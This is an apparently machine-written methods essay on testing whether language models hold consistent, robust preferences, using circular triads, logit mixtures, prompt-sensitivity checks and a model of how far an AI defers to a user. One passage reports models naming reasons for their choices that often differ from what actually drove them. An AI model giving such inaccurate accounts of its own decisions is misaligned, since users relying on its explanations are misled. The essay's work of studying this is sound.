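If a respondent always follows the order rent, commute, quiet, light, balcony, the six flats win 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 contests, so the sum is 20 and T is 0. If the respondent makes one exception and chooses the balcony over the low rent, the wins become 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 0, and T is 3. An exception between two items that are adjacent in the order, such as choosing the balcony over light, creates no cycle, because it only swaps their places.

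A set of three has eight possible outcomes, two of them circular, so coin flips produce 5 circular triads out of 20 on average. The largest possible number, T_max, is 8. In general it is n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number of options and n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number. The *coefficient of consistency*, which M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith introduced in 1940, is

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

A ζ of 1 means the choices contain no cycles. Choosing by coin flip gives an average ζ of about 0.38 with six options but close to 0 with hundreds, so the same ζ is weaker evidence of consistency when there are few options.

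Cycles can also come from noise. One person with the effects in the people's column, who answers each of the 15 tasks once, would produce 4.3 circular triads on average, only slightly fewer than coin flips would, even though this person has a definite order. The count is much more informative if it uses the more frequent choice in each task, over many people or repeated samples. With 200 people, the majority choices would seldom form a cycle. The researcher can also simulate data from the fitted logit, which always has an order, and check whether the real choices contain more cycles than the simulated ones.

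A respondent can pass the test without comparing the flats. Suppose a language model always picks the flat listed first, and the flats in every pair follow the order of one fixed list. The model's choices will then contain no cycles, and its "ranking" will copy the list. Reversing every pair would reverse the ranking, so the test needs to show each pair in both orders.

### Consistent judgments and stable rankings

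In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) applied ζ to decisions about who should get help first. Three small models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled to 8B) compared pairs of households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis and pairs of emergency patients in Boston. The four data sets had between 325 and 698 cases each. Each model judged about 40% of the possible pairs, and the researchers estimated ζ from the sets of three cases in which the model had judged all three pairs.

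They also ran the procedure twice on different random pairs and calculated Kendall's tau between the two final rankings. Tau measures agreement between the two runs, so it can be near 0 even when ζ is 1, as with a judge who strictly follows a new random order each day. It can also be 1 when ζ is low, if a judge repeats the same cycles every day.

For families, Llama had a higher ζ than Qwen (0.87 against 0.79) but a lower tau (0.88 against 0.93). With this many cases, the share of circular triads is about (1 − ζ)/4, so roughly 3% of all sets of three were circular for Llama and 5% for Qwen, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Qwen had the highest tau on all four data sets, but its lead was very small on two of them. For the emergency patients, all three models had a tau between 0.895 and 0.897.

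Pokharel and colleagues recommend a pilot that compares every pair among about 30 cases. If ζ is high but tau is low, the remedy is to compare more pairs. If ζ is low, they argue that more data will not help. This is true of additional pairs, but repeating the same pairs in the opposite order may help, because the models saw each pair in only one order and position effects may have caused some of the cycles.

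### When averaging creates the order

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. The models chose the worse of two one-sentence wrongs, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying exam answers. Each wrong violated one of seven values: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used six sets of wrongs, from most to least severe, and showed every pair in both orders. They read the choice probabilities directly from the model's first answer token. This gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities for each model, or 60 sets in all.

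In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices formed a single order. The model followed that order with a probability of at least 90% in every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that most sets had weak or unstable orderings. But random choices among seven values would form a single order only 0.24% of the time. The 24 sets with cycles also departed only mildly from a single order. Of these, 15 had one circular triad and none had more than 5 among the 35 possible groups of three values, while random choices would produce nearly 9 on average.

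The instability between the two presentation orders is more serious. Reversing the pairs changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 cases. In Grok's fourth set, physical care went from the worst violation to the second least bad. In Gemini's, the ranking almost reversed, which a strong position effect could produce.

The researchers then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many evaluations do. Four of the five models had a clean order after averaging, with physical care first and loyalty last, much like the order most people gave in an earlier study. The paper states that these average orders matched none of the individual sets. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but the paper's detailed results show that GPT-5.2's fourth set had exactly its average order in both presentations. Llama 4's averages instead contained 11 circular triads, more than any of its separate sets.

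Averaging coherent choices can create a cycle. Suppose a respondent picks x over y, y over z and x over z with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The first set gives the order x, y, z, and the second gives y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x.

Averaging over the six sets of wrongs is riskier than averaging over the two presentation orders, because "loyalty" stands for a different act in each set. The study did both, so we can't tell from its results which one produced the clean rankings. People had also rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations in every set, which may explain why physical care came first and loyalty last.

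### Two camps behind one average

Suppose half the people choose flats only by rent and half only by commute, and both flip a coin when the flats tie on the attribute they care about. When one flat has the lower rent and the other the shorter commute, the group splits evenly. When only one of the two attributes differs, 75% choose the better flat. A conditional logit fitted to these shares gives rent and commute the same effect, 1.1, as if everybody found them equally important, although each person considers only one of them.

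Comparing the fitted logit's predictions with the actual choices can show where it fails. When one flat is better on both attributes, the logit predicts that 90% will choose it, but everybody does. Repeated choices by the same person are stronger evidence. Nine of the 31 tasks set a low rent against a short commute. Someone who follows rent picks the cheaper flat in all nine, while an indifferent person picks it in four or five on average. Someone choosing at random would pick the cheaper flat every time, or the one with the shorter commute every time, less than once in 200 attempts.

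A *latent-class logit* uses this information. It assumes that the population consists of a few classes, each with its own effects, and that the researcher does not know who belongs to which. The probability of person n's whole series of choices is

Pₙ = Σ꜀ π꜀ Πₜ P꜀(choice in task t)

where π꜀ is the share of people in class c, and P꜀ is the ordinary logit probability with that class's effects. The product runs over the person's tasks, so it keeps each person's answers together. Maximum likelihood then finds the class sizes and the effects at the same time. For the two camps, it would find two classes of 50%, one with a large effect for rent and none for the commute, and the other the opposite. The number of classes is a decision for the researcher, who can fit one, two and three classes and see which best predicts the choices of people left out of the fit.

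A *mixed logit* replaces the classes with a continuous distribution. The effect of rent might have an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 across people. The formula averages the product of probabilities over this distribution, usually by simulation. The model suits tastes that vary by degree. If people fall into two distinct groups, a bell-shaped distribution would wrongly imply that many people weigh rent and commute about equally.

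A group's choices can also form a cycle when no member's choices do. Suppose a third of people rank low rent first, then a short commute, then a quiet street. Another third rank the commute first, then quiet, then rent, and the rest rank quiet first, then rent, then the commute. Two-thirds then prefer a low rent to a short commute, two-thirds prefer a short commute to a quiet street, and two-thirds prefer a quiet street to a low rent. So a circular triad in pooled choices is not evidence that individuals lack an order.

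### Several orderings in one language model

Repeated samples from a language model are harder to sort into classes. When every call starts a new conversation, nothing links the answers as choices by the same "person", so the only evidence for classes is the pattern of shares across pairs.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine), which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording, the order of the options and the labels. If a respondent has a single ranking and independent noise of the same kind for every item, and chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, then it must choose x over z at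 least 70% of the time. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the models broke this rule more often than sampling error could explain, even with the wording and option order held fixed.

The researchers then fitted a mixture. For each comparison, the model draws one of up to five orderings, and within ordering k it chooses item i over item j with probability

α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

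Here θ is an item's score in that ordering, and α is the chance that a choice is a coin flip instead of a real comparison. Chawla and colleagues tested whether the additional orderings only fitted noise by leaving out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the choices in them. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, and its gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

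On the moral dilemmas, people's choices split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, was roughly the reverse, favoring doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled people's largest one (Spearman's rho of 0.68). In a comparison of averages, Gemma would have looked fairly close to people in general, even though it systematically disagrees with a quarter of the human choices.

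The additional orderings do not always represent competing values. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five to describe its answers about city populations, a question with correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, which looks like unstable knowledge about that city. The number of orderings is also uncertain. In simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well but not five, and several results were close to the limit of five. Chawla and colleagues also say they cannot distinguish a mixture of orderings from noise correlated across comparisons.

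The moral-values study seems to contradict them. It tested whether each set of probabilities could come from any mixture of complete orders, and only 13 of the 60 sets passed. But the two tests ask for different things. Chawla and colleagues asked whether several orderings predict better than one. The moral-values study demanded an exact fit, and any mixture of orders must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

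for every three options. A model that chooses x over y and y over z 99.9% of the time, and x over z 99% of the time, fails this test (0.999 + 0.999 − 0.99 = 1.008), although its order could hardly be clearer. Several orderings can therefore describe a model better than one does without describing it exactly.

### Stated and inferred priorities

A respondent can also simply report what matters most. The report is cheap to collect, but it may not describe the choices.

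In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, researchers had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 14B, each with and without reasoning, choose between drugs, public policies or software tools. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers fitted a logit to the choices in 400 problems for each subject and used it to predict the choices in 100 new ones. For each new problem, they multiplied each attribute's effect by the difference between the options on that attribute, and inferred that the driver was the attribute contributing most to the predicted choice.

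The fitted logit predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute that the language models named matched the inferred one in only 61.0% of cases. Part of this gap is true by definition, because when the logit predicts the wrong option, the attribute it infers favours an option that the language model rejected. A language model that names an attribute favouring its own choice therefore cannot match. If language models nearly always name such an attribute, the match rate among correctly predicted choices is about 76%.

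Close calls explain more of the mismatch between named and inferred attributes. In a separate analysis based on the option the model actually chose, the two differed in 42% of cases when the top two contributions were closest, and in 11% when those contributions were furthest apart. The models also did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced one drug attribute with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, models named the replacement in at most 0.3% of cases.

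In 314 cases where the inferred and named attributes differed, the researchers deleted one of them from the problem and asked again. Deleting the inferred attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, and deleting the named one changed it 36% of the time. The inferred attribute was therefore the better guide to what influenced the choice, but the named one often mattered too.

The medical audit by Yamin and colleagues compares the numerical cost ratio a model states with the ratio its decisions imply. Suppose a missed disease is k times as costly as a false alarm and the model cannot defer. It should then diagnose the disease whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + k). A model that states a ratio of 9 should diagnose above 10%. If it diagnoses only above 25%, it behaves as if the ratio were 3. Asking about a specific patient as well as the task in general tests whether context makes the stated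 ratio more accurate. The inferred costs described the models' later decisions substantially better than the stated costs did.

This inference depends on the model's reported probability. A model that reports 25% but acts on a belief of 10% would appear to have misreported its costs. Yamin and colleagues tried other ways of asking for probabilities and found no significant change in their results.

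People's reports have similar limits. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety, then scored 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Many people rated nearly everything as important (helpfulness and factuality averaged close to 90 out of 100), so the researchers measured each rating relative to the same person's other ratings.

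Whether people's stated priorities matched their scores depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. People who prioritised an attribute did not favour responses that scored higher on a text measure meant to represent it, but they did favour responses from models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. Written requests about a specific feature were a better guide to how people scored that feature. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more.

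### What a mismatch can mean

A mismatch may show that respondents cannot report what drives their choices. The deletion experiment is good evidence of this for language models because it changes the problem itself rather than relying only on the fitted effects. But it shows a tendency over many cases and cannot establish which attribute determined the choice in a particular case.

The choice model may be wrong instead. If people reject every flat above a certain rent and otherwise ignore rent, a logit that assumes a steady effect may rank rent too low, and their statement that rent comes first would be the better description. The researcher should first check that the model predicts new choices well, then check whether the inferred order holds under a different model. The superficial-beliefs results held under two alternative models. Too few choices cause a similar problem. The PRISM participants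 had a median of six conversations each, and Chen and colleagues could estimate individual weights only poorly. Information about the person improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of everybody's choices together.

People can also mean different things by "important". A renter who says that quiet matters most may be thinking of a motorway, while the noisy street in the study is only a bus route. Another may be thinking of rent in general, not the £400 difference in the tasks. The PRISM results are consistent with this, since people's priorities matched the qualities that readers perceived but not the features that software counted. The comparison is fairer with a question that names the levels, such as "Which improvement would matter more to you, a rent of £1,000 instead of £1,400, or a commute of 20 minutes instead of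 45?" If the answer now agrees with the fitted effects, the original mismatch was probably about meaning. Otherwise, poor self-report or a poor choice model becomes more likely.

### What to report when a check fails

If the cycles involve only a few attributes, pairwise results are more accurate than a complete ranking. For example, if commute, quiet and light form a cycle, a report might state that rent beats every other attribute and a balcony loses to every other, and give the pairwise shares for the remaining three without ordering them. Ranking those three second to fourth by their average shares would hide the cycle.

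If the choices come from distinct groups, the researcher should report each group's ranking and share of the population, with the uncertainty of both, and compare the language model with each group separately. In the example of the two camps of renters, a language model that always chooses by rent agrees completely with one half and not at all with the other, which a single rank correlation would not show.

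If a respondent's order reverses when the options swap positions, or the majority choices contain about as many cycles as coin flips would, there is no ranking to report. The researcher should leave that respondent out of any Borda table and report how many were left out for this reason. The choice shares for each task and presentation order are still valid results, and the researcher can still compare them with people's using total-variation distance.

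When stated and inferred priorities differ, the report should list both under separate names. The inferred order is the one to use for predicting choices between similar options, if it has predicted new choices well. The stated order is evidence of what the respondent claims to value, and a user who relies on a model's explanation needs to know how much the two orders differ.

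## Checking how far a result extends beyond its tasks, prompts and people

Even when a single ranking describes a model's choices well and matches people's ranking, the agreement may hold only for one wording of the question, one set of flats or one sample of renters. It may also be high because the model was trained on text about the experiment. Reanalysing the original choices cannot rule out these possibilities, so the checks need new data.

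### Different wordings

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* provides data on how much a fitted preference depends on the prompt. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios that differed in expected return (2% to 18%) and standard deviation (10% to 55%), a measure of risk. For seven open-weight models, they read the scores for the answers "A" and "B" directly, using 680 pairs of portfolios. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they used 400 pairs and sampled 20 answers per task. Every pair appeared in both orders, and the models answered without reasoning. The fitted value of a portfolio was

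V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the model's aversion to risk. β is a ratio of two fitted effects, so, like a willingness to pay, it does not depend on scale.

With the main prompt, all 12 models were averse to risk, and β varied almost fourfold across them. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. The fitted effects imply that Qwen 3 8B would pick the riskier one 82% of the time and Ministral 3 8B 42% of the time.

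The researchers then gave the open-weight models the same choices in a compact list and in sentences with different neutral wording. They also tried the main prompt with randomly drawn pairs. The table shows β multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Main prompt | Compact list | Other sentences | Main prompt, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
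| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 10.0 |

With the compact list, Ministral would pick the riskier portfolio 61% of the time instead of 42%. Llama 3.1 8B went from being the second most risk-averse model to being nearly indifferent to risk.

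The researcher splits this variation between models and prompts by averaging β over the prompts for each model, and over the models for each prompt. He or she attributes differences among the model averages to the models, and differences among the prompt averages to the prompts. The remainder arises because the same change of wording affects β differently in different models. In the first three columns, models account for about 30% of the total sum of squares, prompts for 20% and the remainder for 50%.

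A change that affects all models equally leaves their order intact, but the remainder can reorder them. Spearman's rho between the models' orders is 0.57 for the main prompt and the other sentences, 0.14 for the main prompt and the compact list, and −0.04 for the compact list and the other sentences. The models' 30% share is also weak evidence of lasting differences between them. With seven models and three prompts, their expected share would be about half the remainder's, or roughly 25%, even if there were no lasting differences.

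Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B account for about 70% of the remainder. They also respond least to expected return under the main prompt, and because β is divided by that response, it is less stable for them. The other five models are steadier, but researchers using only one prompt could not have known which models to trust.

Changing the pairs hardly affected the ranking of models (rho of 0.96), so a researcher who drew new tasks but kept the same prompt would have thought the ranking was very robust.

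For the flats, the researcher can write five wordings of the question before collecting data, refit the choice model for each, and report the range of each language model's agreement with people. The researcher should also assign the wordings to people at random, since their answers may change with the wording too.

### New tasks and larger menus

In the portfolio study, the trade-off between risk and return carried over to random pairs, but the strength of the preferences changed. The fitted response to return rose in all seven open-weight models, by 7% to 47%. A researcher who reused the original estimates would have predicted the direction of most choices correctly but underestimated how strongly the models favored one option over the other.

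Adding an option is a harder test. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should not change the odds between those two. Their index equals 1 if the odds stay the same, and its average ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. If every comparison had the average value, the odds would change by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama and 15 for Gemma.

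The same models had looked highly consistent when choosing between two options. All 12 favoured the dominant portfolio whenever there was one, and 11 were transitive in at least 95% of the tests. A model can therefore pass a transitivity test and still choose unpredictably from a longer list.

For the flats, the researcher can hold the effects estimated from pairs fixed, use them to predict the shares in ten new tasks with three flats each, and calculate the total-variation distance between predicted and observed shares. The researcher needs to run the same test with people. If people's shares differ from the prediction in the same direction as the language model's, the two are similar in a way that the fitted effects don't capture.

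Testing the method on a respondent whose preferences are known also helps. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a β of 0.0001 and another to follow a β of 0.0045. On pairs absent from the training data, they estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but intervals calculated from their standard errors narrowly exclude both. The estimation errors are still small compared with the differences between models, so the method can recover a preference that exists. The test used the same kind of portfolio choice as the training, so it does not show that the trained preference would carry over to other decisions, such as choosing a mortgage.

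### New contexts

People weigh attributes differently in different situations, so a model that resembles them should change as they do. Sun and colleagues tested this with their cues for pleasure and practical purchases. They used 100 products, raised the premium version's price in ten steps up to double, and separately varied its described quality. For each model, they then fitted

score gap = a × cue + b × log(ratio) + c × cue × log(ratio) + controls

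where the score gap is the model's score for the premium product minus its score for the standard one, the cue is 1 for pleasure and 0 for practical, and the ratio is the change in price or the relative quality. The coefficient a measures how far the cue moves choices overall, while c measures how far it changes sensitivity to price or quality. Sensitivity to price is negative, so a positive c means that a pleasure cue weakens it, as it does in people.

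The researchers conclude that models' price sensitivity is not unstable in the way people's is, although context still shifts the models' choices. Their price sensitivity did change, but often not as theory predicts for people. Qwen 3 32B, for example, became more sensitive to both price and quality after one pleasure cue and less sensitive to both after another.

The results depended heavily on the type of cue. One type, which contrasted a curated specialist page with a comparison page sorted by price, changed both sensitivities in the predicted directions in six of the ten models. Another, which contrasted shopping out of curiosity with shopping to replace something, did so in none. No model showed the predicted pattern for all five types.

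Context had a much more regular effect on choices. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues placed eight example purchases before a question that had no cue of its own. The models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight examples were practical, compared with 74% when all eight were for pleasure. The cues moved Gemma 3 27B's choices about three times as much as Gemma 3 4B's, so larger models were not reliably steadier.

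A demand forecast from such a model could therefore be right that more people buy expensive jam as a treat, but wrong about how many would stop buying it after a price rise.

In the flat study, the researcher could add "You work from home three days a week" to the prompt for a random half of the people and half of the model's calls. The sentence should reduce the weight of the commute relative to rent. The researcher then compares the reduction in people's weights with the reduction in the model's. A model can match people's original weights but fail this test.

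### Another sample of people

A ranking of models by their closeness to people depends on which people took part. In the flat example, Model A's rank correlation with the people is 1 and Model B's is 0.9. If renters in a second city ranked the commute above the rent but otherwise agreed with the first group, Model B's correlation would be 1 and Model A's would be 0.9.

To test whether a ranking of models holds for other people, the researcher gives the same tasks to a second sample of people, scores every model against each sample separately, and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists of scores. This requires a fair number of models, because two would keep their order half the time by chance, whereas ten would rarely reach a correlation of 0.8 by chance.

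A second sample from the same city shows how much the ranking of models varies through sampling alone, and a sample from another city shows whether the ranking extends to other renters. If the ranking changes between samples from the same city, either the samples are too small or the models are too similar to rank. If it changes only in the second city, the result is real but limited to the first city's renters. The human baseline should come from the same samples.

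### Material the model may have seen

A model's training data may include the questions, answers or a summary of the findings from a published experiment, so the model can reproduce a human result without having similar priorities. Hung and colleagues treated their aggregate results as an upper bound for this reason.

Rewriting old scenarios, as Russo and colleagues did with their moral dilemmas, makes the text harder to recognise, but a model can still draw on the original finding. For example, a model trained on reports that most people would divert a runaway trolley to save five lives can give the same answer about a mine train.

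New scenarios are a better test. The researcher writes tasks with the same structure but a different subject, such as rehearsal rooms for musicians instead of flats, and keeps the human answers unpublished until the model has made its choices, as in the life-story study. The model and two new samples of people complete both the old and new tasks. Suppose the model's rank correlation with people falls from 0.9 on the old tasks to 0.5 on the new ones, while the two human samples agree with each other equally well on both. The model's familiarity with the old tasks is then a likely explanation. If the human samples also agree less on the new tasks, those tasks may be noisier. With a single set of five attributes, such a drop could occur by chance, so the test needs several sets.

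Familiarity might explain part of the cognitive-theory result, because Sun and colleagues took their types of cue from published consumer research. A model could have learned from such work that people choose more expensive things as a treat, without learning how their price sensitivity changes. Cues without a published history could test this possibility.

### Whose preferences the choices follow

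When a model chooses on someone's behalf, its choices may reflect that person's preferences, its own, or both. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, describes this with the Luce Alignment Model. The probability that the AI picks option x from a menu S is

P_AI(x, S) = α × u(x) / Σ u(y) + (1 − α) × v(x) / Σ v(y)

where both sums run over the options y in the menu. Here u(x) is the option's value to the person, v(x) is its value to the AI, and α is *compliance*, the probability that the AI follows the person's preferences instead of its own. Each fraction is a conditional logit, with u and v in place of the exponentials. *Alignment* in this model means that u and v are proportional.

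If the AI's choices match the person's exactly, we can't tell from the choices whether it shares the person's preferences or has different ones and always defers. The difference matters if the AI starts to defer less. Suppose a person picks a cheap flat over a well-located one 60% of the time. One AI would pick the cheap flat 33% of the time by its own preferences, but it defers to the person in 90% of cases. A second AI would pick it 55% of the time by its own preferences and defers in half of cases. Both end up picking it about 57% of the time, so each has a total-variation distance from the person of about 0.03. If both stopped deferring, the first would fall to 33% and the second only to 55%.

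Suleymanov proves that compliance can be recovered when the AI's and the person's choices differ. The data must include choices by both from several menus that share options, such as a set of three flats and a pair from that set. A mixture of two different logits generally violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though each logit satisfies it, and the size of the violation reveals α. For options x and y in menus S and T,

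Δ = P_AI(x, S) P_AI(y, T) − P_AI(y, S) P_AI(x, T)

measures how much the AI's relative choice of x and y changes between the menus. A second quantity, Φ, compares the AI with the person (H) across the same menus:

Φ = P_AI(x, S) P_H(y, T) + P_H(x, S) P_AI(y, T) − P_AI(x, T) P_H(y, S) − P_H(x, T) P_AI(y, S)

Compliance is then α = Δ/Φ, provided that Δ is not zero for the chosen options and menus.

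In Suleymanov's example, a person values three options in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, the AI's own values are 1 : 2 : 3, and the AI's choices give the two equal weight (α = 1/2). With all three on offer, the AI picks each a third of the time and so looks indifferent. Without the third option, it picks the first 7/15 of the time and the second 8/15. Δ is 1/45 and Φ is 2/45, which gives α = 1/2. Subtracting the person's part from the AI's choices then shows that the AI's own preferences are the reverse of the person's.

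The method needs a lot of data. Even with opposite preferences, Δ is only 0.022 in this example. With 1,000 sampled answers per menu, its standard error would be about 0.017, so the violation would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 10,000 answers, the standard error would be about 0.005. Using answer probabilities avoids this problem where a provider reveals them.

Violations of independence can have causes other than a mixture. Buchanan and Foster found large violations in models that had no individual's preferences to follow. The Luce Alignment Model provides a partial check, because it implies that Δ/Φ is the same for every usable pair of options and menus. If the ratio varies by more than sampling error would produce, the mixture is the wrong explanation.

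If the researcher sees only the AI's choices, swapping u with v and α with 1 − α gives the same probabilities. With at least four options, the researcher can usually recover both sets of preferences and measure how far apart they are, but can't tell which set belongs to the person, and so which one the AI ought to follow.

### Whether people's choices are the right target

The case for using human choices as a benchmark is strongest when no answer is correct for everyone. Buchanan and Foster argue that analysis alone can't settle a trade-off between conflicting economic goals, so people have to settle it by preference. For example, how much rent a shorter commute is worth depends on the renter's preferences, and using a model that makes a different trade-off would replace those preferences with different ones.

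People may want an AI system to act differently from a person. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 US adults a scenario in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards a single miner. Each participant judged one of four versions.

| Decision under judgment | Should divert | Diverting is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman's | 73.1% | 71.1% |
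| A robot's | 78.7% | 71.1% |
| A robot's, with its programming by engineers mentioned | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| The engineers', when they program the robot | 65.3% | 62.9% |

The difference between the repairman and the robot was not statistically significant. Mentioning the engineers caused a 10.4-percentage-point drop in the share who thought the robot should divert the train. The evidence that people judge the engineers more strictly than the repairman is weaker (a gap of 7.8 percentage points, p = 0.058).

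Earlier experiments reviewed by Chen and Xie found different standards for humans and machines. When saving several people required using one person as a means, more participants thought a robot should do it than thought a human should. When resources were scarce, people were more likely to want an AI system than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit. So even a model that allocated kidneys exactly as people do might not allocate them as people want a model to.

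A researcher can test whether people's own choices match what they want from an assistant by asking three groups different questions. One group says which flat they would choose, a second says which flat an assistant should choose for them, and a third says how designers should make the assistant choose. If the fitted effects differ across the three groups, an assistant should not be scored on how well it agrees with the first.

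Human choices also contain errors and prejudices, such as landlords' discrimination, that a model should not copy. A shopping agent that became less sensitive to price whenever a page called the purchase a treat would choose more like a person, but sellers could exploit it by describing their products that way. Before removing such effects, someone has to decide which are mistakes, because some shoppers really are willing to pay more for a treat. One way to find out is to show people the choices they made with and without the cue and ask which they stand by.

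An assistant that works for one renter should follow that renter's priorities, even if most people have others. For decisions that affect everyone, a survey majority does not establish what is right, and copying the whole distribution of answers can be worse. Across the four versions of the mine-train scenario, 71% of participants said that the train should be diverted. A model with a total-variation distance of zero from them would divert it in a random 71% of cases, which no participant proposed. A model that stands in for survey respondents, however, should reproduce the 71%.
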